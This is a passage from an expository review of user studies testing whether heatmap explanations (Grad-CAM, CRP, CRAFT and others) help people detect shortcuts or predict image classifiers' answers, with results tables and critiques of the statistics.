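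The researchers trained two VGG-16 networks. In the first network's training photos, they added the border to only 30 classes, so that it became a clue. For the second, they added it to every photo, which made it useless as a clue. All the test photos had the border. Cropping it out lowered the first network's score for the class by 31.2% on average, and the second network's by 0.3%. This check is stricter than a low spurious score, because it also rules out a substantial effect that doesn't change the predicted class.

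The study compared four standard heatmaps with a new method called Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP). CRP builds on Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which starts with the network's output score and passes it back towards the pixels. At each layer, it divides the score of a cell $j$ among the cells that fed into it:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the part of the score that has arrived at cell $j$, $z_{ij}$ is what cell $i$ contributed to cell $j$, and $z_j$ is the sum of all contributions to cell $j$. LRP combines the contributions of all channels into one heatmap, while CRP passes back only what flows through one chosen channel, producing a separate heatmap for each. CRP also shows other photos for which that channel mattered most. A user who sees a bright border in the heatmap next to several other photos with borders can conclude that the channel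 responds to borders.

The participants were 125 workers on Mechanical Turk, 25 for each method. Each worker judged 14 predictions, seven from each network. No group judged predictions without explanations, but both networks received bordered photos from the same 30 classes, so workers could not tell from the photos which network had produced the explanation, and 50% is a fair baseline.

| Display | Accuracy | Confidence | Perceived clarity |
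|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| CRP | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |

Workers with Grad-CAM got about nine of 14 answers right, compared with the seven expected from guessing. Workers with CRP got about 11 right. Those with Integrated Gradients did no better than chance but were the most confident. Like the caption study, this result is evidence against using people's confidence or satisfaction to decide which explanation works.

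SHAP, like LIME, explains a prediction by removing patches of the photo. Achtibat and colleagues note that the border ran through many patches, so removing some of them might leave the border mostly intact. The study didn't include LIME, but LIME would probably have the same difficulty with a shortcut that stretches across the whole image.

With all five methods, workers were better at recognising that the border mattered than at recognising that it didn't. Those with Grad-CAM said that it had affected 74.9% of the predictions where it had, but also 47.4% of those where it hadn't. If one model in ten relied on the border, a user who judged one prediction from each model with Grad-CAM would be right about 15% of the time when they reported a problem. With CRP, whose false-alarm rate was 27.4%, they would be right about 27% of the time. Looking at more predictions from each model would help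 only if the errors differed from photo to photo.

The maps probably caused some of the false alarms, since the researchers occasionally saw a disproportionate amount of relevance on the border for the network that didn't use it. The wording of the question may have caused others, because someone who is asked whether a border matters can take any brightness near the edge of the photo as evidence that it does.

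CRP's lead of 17 points over Grad-CAM is large and statistically significant, but it isn't clear which part of the display produced it. Workers with CRP saw four channels, each with a heatmap, a cut-out of the photo, example photos and a suggested name. A program generated the names, and Achtibat and colleagues, who knew what they were looking for, then refined some by hand. A worker who read a name that described a border could have answered without understanding the heatmaps. A version without names would have shown whether the lead depended on them.

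### Known and unknown shortcuts

In the caption and border studies, the researchers named the suspicious feature, put it in every photo and asked only whether it mattered. People still did little better than chance with most of the single heatmaps. They knew which feature to check, but couldn't tell whether brightness over it meant that the network depended on it.

Adebayo and colleagues advise people who want to confirm a visible shortcut to use images that contain it and to generate the map for the class associated with it. Heatmaps made this way can look very convincing. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) includes LRP maps for a classifier that uses a watermark to help distinguish smiling from non-smiling faces, and describes the watermark as clearly visible in the maps. But the researchers already knew about the watermark,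 and the false-alarm results suggest that a sound model's map might have looked convincing to them too.

Someone who already suspects a particular feature also has better options than a heatmap. The researchers tested their own networks without heatmaps. They removed the captions, showed the network empty backgrounds, pasted in hospital tags or cropped out the border, and looked at how the predictions changed. Developers can do the same with their own models. Heatmaps would be most valuable when nobody suspects a feature yet, and that was clearly true only of the unwarned participants in the 2022 study.

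To find a shortcut she doesn't already know about, a user must also come across an image that contains it. If a tag appears on 5% of the X-rays and an engineer looks at ten of them at random, there is a 60% chance that none will have the tag. The husky experiment avoided this problem because five of the ten photos had snow. Submodular pick might help by choosing images with different explanations, but none of these studies tested it. Adebayo and colleagues tried ACE, an automatic method that divides images into segments and uses these as candidate concepts for TCAV. It isolated the tag in only 25% of their examples and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

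The best evidence that heatmaps can lead to an unexpected shortcut comes from an analysis without participants. Achtibat and colleagues examined a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet. Its heatmap for a photo of a safe had a bright horizontal band where the photo had a watermark. They used CRP to find the channels that responded to the watermark, then searched for other photos in which one of these channels mattered. They found similar watermarks, some of them difficult to see, on photos of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. They also switched off the 20 most relevant channels one after another. The network could still recognise the safe, so the watermark had helped but had not been decisive.

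The researchers used the heatmap as a lead and checked it by intervening in the network. Participants in the four user studies couldn't cover a caption or crop a border to see whether the prediction changed, so they had to decide from the display alone.

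## The husky and wolf test repeated with a comparison group (2022)

Colin and colleagues asked people to predict a model's answers, whereas participants in the studies with planted captions, backgrounds and tags gave their opinion of a model. One of the three tests again used huskies and wolves. The study, first posted in 2021 and presented at a machine-learning conference in 2022, included a no-explanation group and a placebo group. Heatmaps helped participants in the husky and wolf test, and Grad-CAM helped most.

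### Learning to predict the classifier

The participants were Mechanical Turk workers, who earned $1.40 for five to eight minutes of work. In each of three rounds, they studied five photos, each shown with the classifier's prediction and, in most groups, a heatmap. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new photos shown without heatmaps. They could look back at the first five photos during this test.

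The classifier misclassified half of the photos, so someone who simply named the animal would be right about half the time, no better than guessing. To do well, workers had to notice that the classifier called a husky on snow a wolf.

Each test had eight separate groups of about 30 people. One group saw no explanations, and the placebo group saw heatmaps of whatever stands out to the eye in a photo. The other six each saw a different kind of heatmap: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, Gradient × Input or Occlusion. Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value. Occlusion covers the photo one square at a time and records how much the classifier's score changes.

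LIME was not among the six methods, although its inventors had devised the husky test. Occlusion is the closest substitute because it also removes parts of the photo, but unlike LIME, it doesn't fit a linear model to the classifier's outputs. The results are direct evidence about Grad-CAM but only indirect evidence about LIME.

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people and analysed 723 of them, 240 to 242 per test. They dropped the rest for failing a practice session, a quiz on the instructions, or a catch question that repeated a training photo whose answer was still available. To pass the practice session, people had to use heatmaps to work out a simple model's rule, then correctly predict its answers for five cat photos. The screening removed careless workers, but probably also some people who couldn't make sense of heatmaps, so the results may be too optimistic for untrained users.

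### The utility score

Colin and colleagues measure how useful an explanation is by dividing the accuracy of people who trained with it by the accuracy of people who trained without it. After $K$ training photos, the score is

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\bigl(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\bigr)}{P\bigl(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\bigr)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer for a new photo $x$, and $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the answer predicted by a person who saw explanations during training. $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who studied the same photos without explanations. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference.

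On huskies and wolves, the Grad-CAM group predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the answers correctly in the three rounds. The group without explanations managed 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%. Averaging the three ratios gives the overall utility:

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{77.6}{55.7} + \frac{85.7}{66.2} + \frac{84.1}{62.9}\right) = \frac{1.39 + 1.29 + 1.34}{3} = 1.34$$

A utility of 1.34 therefore means about a third more correct predictions, or roughly 17 instead of 13 over the 21 test photos.

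The highest possible score depends on how well people do without help. If they already get 80% right, even a perfect explanation can't score above 1.25. The table therefore lists average accuracy over the three rounds, with utility in brackets. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over the group without explanations. The other two tests used leaves from two plant families and photos of two fox species.

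| Group | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Placebo | 58.6% (0.95) | 76.7% (1.02) | 56.1% (0.94) |
| Gradient | 65.6% (1.06) | 84.8%* (1.13) | 60.0% (1.00) |
| Gradient × Input | 65.7% (1.06) | 79.6% (1.05) | 56.7% (0.95) |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% (1.15) | 83.4%* (1.11) | 58.7% (0.98) |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0%* (1.20) | 85.0%* (1.13) | 55.6% (0.93) |
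| Occlusion | 74.9%* (1.22) | 82.6% (1.10) | 55.4% (0.92) |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5%* (1.34) | 82.6% (1.10) | 53.7% (0.90) |

### What the husky result confirms

Three groups scored significantly higher on huskies and wolves than the group without explanations: those shown Grad-CAM (p < 0.001), Occlusion (p = 0.01) and SmoothGrad (p = 0.034). Colin and colleagues call the overall effect medium, with an η² of 0.089, so a person's group accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores. That figure seems low given their F statistic of 9.19, which would imply about 22% if each person contributed one score. They may have included the variation between each person's three rounds. Either way, the figure averages over all eight groups, including some in which the heatmaps hardly helped, so it understates the effect of Grad-CAM.

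Group size matters for the smaller differences. When Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the task for *VisionLogic*, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. If the same was true in 2022, the difference between two groups of 30 would have a standard error of about five points. Grad-CAM's lead of 21 points is about four times that, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

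The placebo group scored three points below the group without explanations, well within the margin of error. Colin and colleagues take the lower score as a sign that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but their data are too weak to support this, and on the leaves the placebo group did slightly better than the group without explanations. The placebo result still makes it unlikely that Grad-CAM helped simply by holding people's attention. Its users also spent less time on the task, 169 seconds on average, compared with 208 to 221 for users of the other five methods.

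In the 2016 experiment, mentions of snow rose from 12 of 27 students to 25, but a second look or a repeated question could have contributed to the rise. Neither can explain the difference between the groups in the 2022 study, because they all had the same number of rounds and questions.

The two experiments can be compared roughly by assuming that everyone in 2022 either knew the snow rule and made no mistakes or guessed. Under that assumption, about 23% of the people without explanations had found the rule, and about 65% of those with Grad-CAM. Both shares are lower than in 2016, which isn't surprising, since the 2016 students had taken a machine-learning course and the evaluators counted any mention of snow. The increase is similar, at a little over 40 percentage points in 2022 and 48 in 2016.

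Colin and colleagues did not try to reproduce the fall in trust, and did not ask people whether they would trust or use the classifier. They also had no reliable classifier for comparison, so the test can't measure false alarms.

The high error rate also makes the test unlike the usual search for a hidden shortcut, because a developer who saw a classifier get half of its photos wrong would reject it without looking at any heatmaps. Balancing the photos was a sensible way to keep people from relying on what they knew about dogs, but it means the experiment measures how well people learn a classifier's rule once they can see its failures.

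The rule the researchers had planted was again easy to see, because it concerned the background, which takes up much of the photo. A coarse Grad-CAM map can mark a field of snow very well, but it might be much less helpful for a small tag or a blurred background, like those in Adebayo and colleagues' X-ray tests.

### Leaves and foxes

In the leaf test, people had to predict how a network would classify leaves from the birch family (Betulaceae) and the bittersweet family (Celastraceae). Colin and colleagues chose families that people can't tell apart by leaf shape, so that participants would have to look at details such as the veins and the edge. They wanted to know whether heatmaps can teach laypeople what a network has learned about a difficult task.

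The animal photos were balanced between right and wrong predictions, but the leaf photos were not, because few participants would know anything about these plants. As long as the network was accurate, learning to predict its answers was therefore much the same as learning to recognise the leaves. This may be why *Trustworthy Machine Learning* says the leaf participants were scored on how well they classified the leaves, although utility is defined by comparing their answers with the network's.

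All six methods raised accuracy on the leaves, but only the gains from plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significant. The gains look small next to Grad-CAM's on huskies and wolves, partly because people were already 75% accurate on the leaves without help, which limits the highest possible utility to 1.33. SmoothGrad closed about 40% of the gap between unaided accuracy and a perfect score, compared with 54% for Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves.

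Grad-CAM's users scored 82.6% on the leaves, less than one point below the users of Integrated Gradients, whose improvement was significant. The groups are far too small to separate the two methods, so this result doesn't show that Grad-CAM failed. Plain gradients were almost useless for the huskies but among the best methods for the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that a method's level of detail has to suit the feature. Plain gradients break up a large area like a snowy background into scattered specks, which are hard to recognise as one thing. On a leaf, the important features are fine lines, and a coarse map covers them with a blob. This explanation is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the results and didn't test it on other features.

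In the fox test, participants predicted whether a network would label a photo "kit fox" or "red fox". The network was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with no planted shortcut. Colin and colleagues picked these species because the network often confuses them, so half of the examples could again be ones it got wrong. They also knew that Nguyen and colleagues had found heatmaps of little use on ImageNet photos.

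None of the six methods helped. Plain gradients matched the group without explanations, and the other five scored lower, with Grad-CAM last at 53.7%. The differences between the groups were not significant, so this isn't evidence that heatmaps did harm. But the method that worked best on the huskies had no visible benefit in the one test where the network's mistakes arose naturally.

The experiment can't distinguish between two possible explanations for the fox result. Either the heatmaps failed to convey the network's rule, or the network was weighing many small cues and had no rule that a person could learn from 15 photos. With huskies and wolves, the researchers knew that a simple rule existed. To find out whether one existed for the foxes, they could have had experts study the network at length, then given participants the experts' best description of it. If even those participants had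 scored around 60%, the heatmaps would probably not be the cause of the fox result.

### Where a network looks and what it finds there

Colin and colleagues tested three possible reasons for the failure on foxes. The first was that the heatmaps were unfaithful, marking regions that mattered little to the network. They measured faithfulness with a deletion test, which removes the pixels a heatmap ranks highest and records how far the network's score falls. Faithfulness did not explain the results. The fox heatmaps were not noticeably less faithful, and on the other two tests the most faithful methods tended to be among the least useful. Two other measures of faithfulness were no better at predicting which heatmaps would help people.

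The researchers find this alarming, since many developers of new methods use such scores to show progress. The finding is a good reason not to substitute a deletion score for a user study. The researchers also suggest that too much attention to faithfulness makes explanations less useful. The finding supports this only weakly, because they compared just six methods, which also differ in how coarse and noisy their pictures are.

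The second candidate was visual complexity. Colin and colleagues estimated how complicated each heatmap looks by measuring how well it compresses as a JPEG, since simple pictures compress better. Simpler heatmaps were clearly more useful on the huskies. There was no clear pattern on the leaves, and the fox heatmaps were no more complex than the others.

The third was that the highlighted regions looked too similar. For each method, the researchers cut out the patches its heatmaps marked as most important for each of the two classes and compared them using LPIPS, which approximates how similar two pictures look to people. They report a strong correlation between this similarity and utility, with the heatmaps helping less when the patches were more alike.

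They argue from this that a heatmap shows where the important evidence is, but not what about that place matters. If a map lights up over a fox's ears, the network could be responding to their width, their pointed tips or something else. The location is enough when the background is planted, because anyone can see that one patch is snow and the other isn't. But if two foxes look similar, the map may mark the ears in both, and the user still can't tell which ears lead to which answer.

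The argument convincingly describes what a heatmap contains, but the correlation adds little support. The published scores for six methods and three tests give a correlation of about −0.75 between similarity and utility. Most of that comes from differences between the tests rather than between methods within a test, so there are effectively only three cases. Three tests can be ranked in six ways, so an irrelevant property has a one-in-six chance of ranking them in the same order as usefulness. The fox test also differs from the husky test in many other respects, including the network, its training data and the absence of a planted rule.

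Within each test, the correlation is −0.97 for the huskies, −0.62 for the leaves and −0.31 for the foxes. With only six methods per test, the husky correlation is the only one clearly stronger than chance. But it may have a trivial cause. A method that finds the planted background will pick out snow for one class and bare ground for the other, so a low similarity score may just mean that the method found the shortcut.

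The similarity scores also do not separate the tests as neatly as the account requires. Colin and colleagues write that similarity was clearly higher for the foxes than for the other two datasets, which is true on average. But Integrated Gradients scored 0.411 on the leaves, just above the highest fox score of 0.410, and it still helped people significantly.

### Showing people concepts

If heatmaps fail because they leave out the "what", an explanation that includes it should help with the foxes. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) tested this in *CRAFT* using the same protocol. The team included all four researchers from the earlier study.

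CRAFT looks for patterns that recur in the photos a network assigns to a class. It cuts the photos into many smaller crops and records the network's activations for each crop in a table $A$, with one row per crop. It then approximates this table as a product of two smaller ones that contain no negative numbers:

$$\min_{U \geq 0,\; W \geq 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - U W^{\top} \rVert_F^2$$

Each column of $W$ is a pattern of activations, which Fel and colleagues call a concept, and $U$ records how strongly each crop expresses each concept. The user sees the crops that express a concept most strongly. CRAFT estimates each concept's importance by randomly varying the strengths of the concepts and measuring how much of the change in output is due to each one. It also draws a heatmap for each concept.

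In one of their examples, a network labelled a photo of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". An ordinary heatmap shows only which parts of the photo mattered. CRAFT's crops suggest the network had responded to dirt and something like ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow.

Fel and colleagues tested the full version of CRAFT, a second version with the crops but no heatmaps, and ACE, the automatic concept method that Adebayo and colleagues had tried on the hospital tags. The table shows average accuracy, with the 2022 baseline and Grad-CAM scores for comparison.

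| Display | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation (2022) | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Grad-CAM (2022) | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT, crops only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT, crops and heatmaps | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

On huskies and wolves, CRAFT had a utility of 1.53, and its users predicted 97.3% of the classifier's answers in the second round. The crops alone did about as well as Grad-CAM alone, and the combination did better than either, as one would expect if "where" and "what" complement each other. On the leaves, CRAFT came first, but only one point ahead of SmoothGrad.

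CRAFT didn't help at all on the foxes, where its utility was 0.87. This counts against the claim that missing "what" information caused the earlier failure. The claim could still be right, since CRAFT's concepts may have been too vague to distinguish the two species. But the result fits equally well with the possibility that the network's confusions followed no rule simple enough to learn.

Fel and colleagues recruited people only for the three new displays, 22 to 32 in each group, and reused the earlier scores for everything else. The new workers took part at a different time and under slightly different entry requirements, so the comparison with the baseline is not randomized. Fel and colleagues also call CRAFT's improvement significant without reporting a test for it. The missing test hardly matters for the huskies, where the lead is 33 points, but it does matter for the leaves.

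### A different team repeats the test

Geng and colleagues had no connection with the earlier team and recruited a new baseline group. They used the protocol to test their own method, VisionLogic, with 531 people from the survey platform Prolific, and analysed data from 465 of them. VisionLogic finds the few internal features that are enough to reproduce a prediction. For each feature, it uses Grad-CAM to propose a region of the photo, blurs that region, and accepts it only if the feature then switches off. If Grad-CAM finds no such region, VisionLogic tries a related method. Participants saw boxes around the accepted regions.

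On huskies and wolves, VisionLogic's users correctly predicted 85.3% of the network's answers, compared with 68.2% for people without explanations. This gave a utility of 1.25, and the difference was significant (p = 0.03). The placebo's utility was 0.92, again slightly below the baseline. A second team has therefore found that showing people image regions can help them learn the snow rule. Its method relies partly on Grad-CAM but checks Grad-CAM's suggestions against the network.

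CRAFT's users scored 60.5% in the study by Geng and colleagues, for a utility of 0.89, down from the 94.5% and 1.53 that Fel and colleagues had reported. The display is a likely reason. Geng and colleagues showed every method's results as boxes to make the comparison fair, which may have removed the example crops meant to show what each concept was. The photos and the number of training examples also differed. In both studies, the researchers' own method scored highest, whereas Colin and colleagues had compared only existing methods in 2022.

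Geng and colleagues also criticise the earlier statistics and use rank-based tests instead. Standard analysis of variance assumes roughly normal scores, but accuracy can't exceed 100%, and many participants came close to that limit. The objection is reasonable and could matter for a borderline result like SmoothGrad's p = 0.034 on the huskies, but it is unlikely to overturn Grad-CAM's much larger lead.

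Their other two tests are less informative because people did well even without explanations. The leaves were no longer available, so they used otters and beavers instead. The baseline group scored 89% and VisionLogic's users scored 98%, but the difference was not significant. On the foxes, no method beat the baseline, and Geng and colleagues see the same trend as in the earlier work. But their baseline was 86%, compared with 60% in 2022, so the photos or the network's mistakes must have been much easier to predict. Nobody in this experiment saw an ordinary Grad-CAM heatmap, so Grad-CAM's utility of 1.34 on huskies and wolves still comes from one group of about 30 people.

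## Choosing a model or a prediction with heatmaps, retested (2021 to 2023)

The rerun of the husky test measured how well people learn a classifier's rule. The LIME and Grad-CAM papers also claimed that explanations help people choose the better of two models and decide whether to trust a single prediction. Three teams tested these claims between 2021 and 2023 and found little or no benefit from heatmaps, although one of the studies was too small to support firm conclusions.

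### A bus detector and a car detector

*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) asked people with some machine-learning experience to choose between two networks meant to detect buses and trains. The researchers trained the working network on correctly labelled photos. For the faulty one, they labelled photos of cars, vans and trucks as "bus or train" and left out real buses and trains.

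Participants first studied 32 photos with each network's prediction and confidence. Sixteen photos showed a bus or train, and eight of the others showed a car. Participants then answered 15 questions. In 12 of them, they saw a new photo without the predictions and judged which network was more likely to get it right. In the other three, they chose which network a company should use at a station if it mainly wanted to avoid false detections or missed vehicles.

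Im and colleagues randomly assigned 42 people to seven groups. One group saw no explanations. The others saw maps from SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or an invented method called the oracle, either with the 32 examples only or with both the examples and the test questions. The researchers had also considered LIME, but chose the two real methods with the simplest maps.

The oracle maps encoded the answer to each question. If a network predicted "present", its map marked a vehicle, or an arbitrary rectangle if there was no vehicle. If it predicted "absent", the map marked some other object. When both networks made the same prediction, their maps marked the same object, and the more confident network's map was brighter. Anyone who understood this code could have answered all 12 photo questions correctly. Im and colleagues used the oracle as an approximate upper limit on how much a heatmap could help.

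The differences in the table are in percentage points, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from the published accuracies.

| Display | People | Correct | Difference from no explanation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 6 | 67.8% | | |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 5 | 80.0% | +12 (−1 to +25) | 0.074 |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 7 | 68.6% | +1 (−12 to +14) | 0.906 |
| Oracle, examples only | 6 | 72.2% | +4 (−9 to +18) | 0.518 |
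| SmoothGrad, throughout | 6 | 48.9% | −19 (−33 to −5) | 0.010 |
| Grad-CAM, throughout | 6 | 66.7% | −1 (−15 to +13) | 0.875 |
| Oracle, throughout | 6 | 75.6% | +8 (−5 to +21) | 0.249 |

A low p-value is more likely to occur by chance across six comparisons than in one, so Im and colleagues divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by six. None of the p-values was below the resulting threshold of 0.0083.

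This result fails to show a benefit, which is much weaker than showing that there is none. Each group's accuracy has a margin of error of about ten points, and even a true gain of 15 points would have reached the threshold only about four times in ten. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the published margins treat 90 answers from six people as independent, even though someone who misunderstands the maps will tend to get many questions wrong.

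Participants' written comments suggest a possible reason for the 31-point gap between the two SmoothGrad groups, the most striking figure in the table. Of the 18 people who saw maps only with the examples, seven said they had matched the test photos to similar examples, compared with one of the 18 who saw maps throughout. Three of those who saw maps throughout described only how they read the maps, and people could easily misread SmoothGrad maps. One participant took a large number of highlighted pixels as a sign that the network was confused, while another thought it meant the network was less likely to miss a vehicle. But the two groups had only 11 people in total, so two or three who took the maps to mean the opposite of what they showed could account for much of the gap.

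### What participants made of the oracle

The oracle's weak result is surprising because the maps contained the answers. One person who saw the maps throughout worked out most of the code and used it to choose. Others thought that one network looked for smooth lines and the other for odd shapes, or that one was bad. Im and colleagues don't report telling participants the rules, so they apparently had to decode an unfamiliar display from 32 examples. The oracle is therefore an upper limit on the information in a heatmap, but a well-explained display might be more useful than the oracle was.

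Oracle users did describe the faulty network better. Five of 12 mentioned that it mistook cars or other vehicles for buses and trains, compared with one of six people without explanations. A gap at least this large in the oracle's favour would arise by chance about 30% of the time. Only three of the 24 people with real heatmaps mentioned the problem, so the paper's general claim that explanations helped people describe the models doesn't apply to SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM.

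The same participants also did a task in which the heatmaps may have distracted them. They saw the sound network's prediction for a photo and had to say whether it would change after the researchers blurred a large, randomly placed box. People without explanations answered 56.9% correctly, and the groups with maps scored between 54.2% and 68.1%, again without a significant difference. In the examples, blurring never turned "absent" into "present". Five of the six people without explanations described this simple pattern, compared with three of the 24 who saw real heatmaps and four of the 12 who saw the oracle.

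The difference between the no-explanation group and participants who saw real heatmaps is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.002), even with so few people. It may partly reflect what participants chose to write about, since those with heatmaps had more to comment on. Overlooking the pattern did not visibly lower participants' scores.

### Why this differs from the 2017 reliability rating

In the rating study by Selvaraju and colleagues, both networks had made the same correct prediction, so participants could compare them only by the displays. Im and colleagues gave all participants both networks' predictions on 32 photos. One participant without heatmaps counted 15 mistakes by the faulty network and seven by the sound one. Those counts are a good reason to prefer the sound network, even without heatmaps.

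The heatmaps therefore had to improve on a baseline of 68%. The fault was also visible in the predictions. If a network answers "present" for a photo of a car, a bright patch over the car adds little information. The newsgroup choice in the LIME paper was different because the predictions favoured the worse classifier, which left an important error for the explanations to correct.

Both Grad-CAM results can be right, because Im and colleagues asked whether the coarse heatmap improves a choice people can already make from predictions. The 2023 task is closer to a developer's situation, but the sample is too small to support a confident conclusion.

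### Accepting or rejecting one prediction

Ribeiro and colleagues tested trust in single predictions only on simulated users, which were given the untrustworthy words in advance. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested 320 laypeople and 11 machine-learning experts. Participants saw a photo with a network's answer and confidence, such as "lorikeet, 43%", and said whether the answer was right. Half of the laypeople saw photos from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and the others saw photos of different dog breeds.

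Each layperson saw one of five displays. One group saw only the confidence score. Three groups also saw a heatmap, made by Grad-CAM, Extremal Perturbation or a program that marks conspicuous objects. Extremal Perturbation searches for the small part of a photo that best preserves the network's score. The program that marks conspicuous objects did not use the classifier, so its maps served as placebo explanations. The fifth group saw the photo's "nearest neighbours", the three training photos of the predicted class whose representations in the network were most similar to the photo's.

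Everyone, including the group without explanations, first read a short definition of the predicted class and saw three sample photos of it, which helped people who didn't know the class name. The researchers dropped participants who failed a set of easy questions mixed in with the test.

| Display in addition to the confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
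| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Placebo heatmap | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference on ImageNet. Each group had about 30 people, who each gave 30 scored answers, and the 95% interval for Grad-CAM's effect runs from a loss of about four points to a gain of about four. This result is much better evidence against a large benefit than the bus study is. Grad-CAM also did no better than the placebo, so there is no sign that information about the classifier helped.

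On ImageNet, people did significantly better with nearest neighbours than with Grad-CAM or the placebo, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report a significant advantage over the confidence score alone. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with nearest neighbours or Extremal Perturbation than with the confidence score alone. Similar photos help when the right and wrong classes look different, as with a bee-eater labelled "lorikeet". But if a network confuses two nearly identical breeds, three photos of the wrong breed will make its answer more convincing. Grad-CAM's small loss on dogs was not significant, so the paper's statement that attribution maps hurt performance there fits Extremal Perturbation better.

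The experts' results did not favour Grad-CAM either. The five who used it got 68.0% right, compared with 76.7% for the six who used nearest neighbours. These groups are tiny, and no expert worked without explanations, so the result can't show whether Grad-CAM raised or lowered their accuracy.

### The effect of having more wrong predictions

Two thirds of the test predictions were wrong, half of them because the researchers had imperceptibly altered the photos to cause errors. Someone who rejected every prediction would have scored about 67%, not far below the 72.4% scored by participants who were shown confidence scores. On the unaltered photos, half of which the network had misclassified, participants accepted more than 60% of its predictions.

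The study's appendix separates right from wrong predictions on these unaltered photos, which makes it possible to see what Grad-CAM changed.

| Share of predictions accepted | Right, ImageNet | Wrong, ImageNet | Right, dogs | Wrong, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 85.6% | 39.2% | 75.1% | 58.3% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 40.6% | 77.9% | 60.5% |

People who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps accepted slightly more predictions, both right and wrong. On dogs, people accepted right predictions 17 points more often than wrong ones, with or without the heatmap, so Grad-CAM did not help them tell the two apart. On ImageNet, the gap was only about two points larger with the heatmap.

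Accepting more predictions can raise people's accuracy when most of the predictions are right. Nguyen and colleagues considered photos in their usual ImageNet distribution, where about two thirds are easy and correctly classified. They estimated that people would be right 84.8% of the time with confidence scores alone and 88.8% with Grad-CAM, and they attribute the four-point gain to the heatmaps.

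Nearly all of that gain comes from photos that the network had classified correctly and with high confidence. People without heatmaps wrongly rejected eight of 103 such predictions, and people with Grad-CAM rejected two of 101. The difference could well be due to chance. If it is real, Grad-CAM mostly helped people accept predictions that were already likely to be right. On wrong predictions, Grad-CAM users did slightly worse overall.

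The dog photos show that such a gain may mean little. For them, the same calculation gives 79.8% with Grad-CAM and 76.5% with confidence alone, but someone who accepted every prediction without looking would be right 82.5% of the time. If heatmaps are meant to catch a network's mistakes, the wrong predictions are what matter, and people missed about as many of them with Grad-CAM as without it.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the maps usually marked the main object, whether the network was right or wrong. In dog images, Grad-CAM often highlighted the whole face, which is a sensible place to look for any breed, so a map can be in exactly the right place without helping people spot a wrong label. They also compared people's accuracy with three common scores for how well a heatmap locates the object, and found no correlation above 0.22.

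### HIVE: judging a prediction without its name

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) hid the class names to test whether people could judge a prediction from the heatmap itself. When the names are visible, a person can often reject "airliner" for a photo of a dog without seeing a heatmap. The study tested four explanation methods, including Grad-CAM, on bird species and ImageNet photos, and recruited 50 Mechanical Turk workers for each combination of method and task.

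In one task, workers saw ten photos, each with a heatmap for the predicted class. The network had classified five correctly and five incorrectly. Workers used a four-point scale to rate how confident they were that each prediction was right, and the researchers reduced these ratings to "correct" or "incorrect".

| Predictions that workers believed, with Grad-CAM | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
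| ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |

Workers believed most of the wrong predictions. Overall, they judged about 53% of the bird predictions and 58% of the ImageNet predictions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. In a version of the task in *HIVE*'s supplementary material, workers also saw three example photos of the predicted class. They recognised more of the right predictions, but still believed 63.2% of the wrong ones on birds and 56.4% on ImageNet.

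Kim, Meister and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions, and call this confirmation bias. Participants did trust wrong predictions, but the study can't establish that the heatmaps caused this, because it had no group without explanations. It left out such a group because its members would have had no relevant information, which makes 50% a fair baseline for accuracy. But those people might still have answered "correct" well over half the time if they assumed that a published network is usually right.

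HIVE's main task reduced this problem by asking workers to choose between four heatmaps of the same photo, each for a different unnamed class. The maps were for the network's four highest-scoring classes, or for its top three and the true class if its prediction was wrong. Workers tried to pick the true class and, separately, the class the network had predicted. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

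| Grad-CAM, correct choices | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True class, birds | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Predicted class, birds | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| True class, ImageNet | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| Predicted class, ImageNet | 48.0% | 35.6% |

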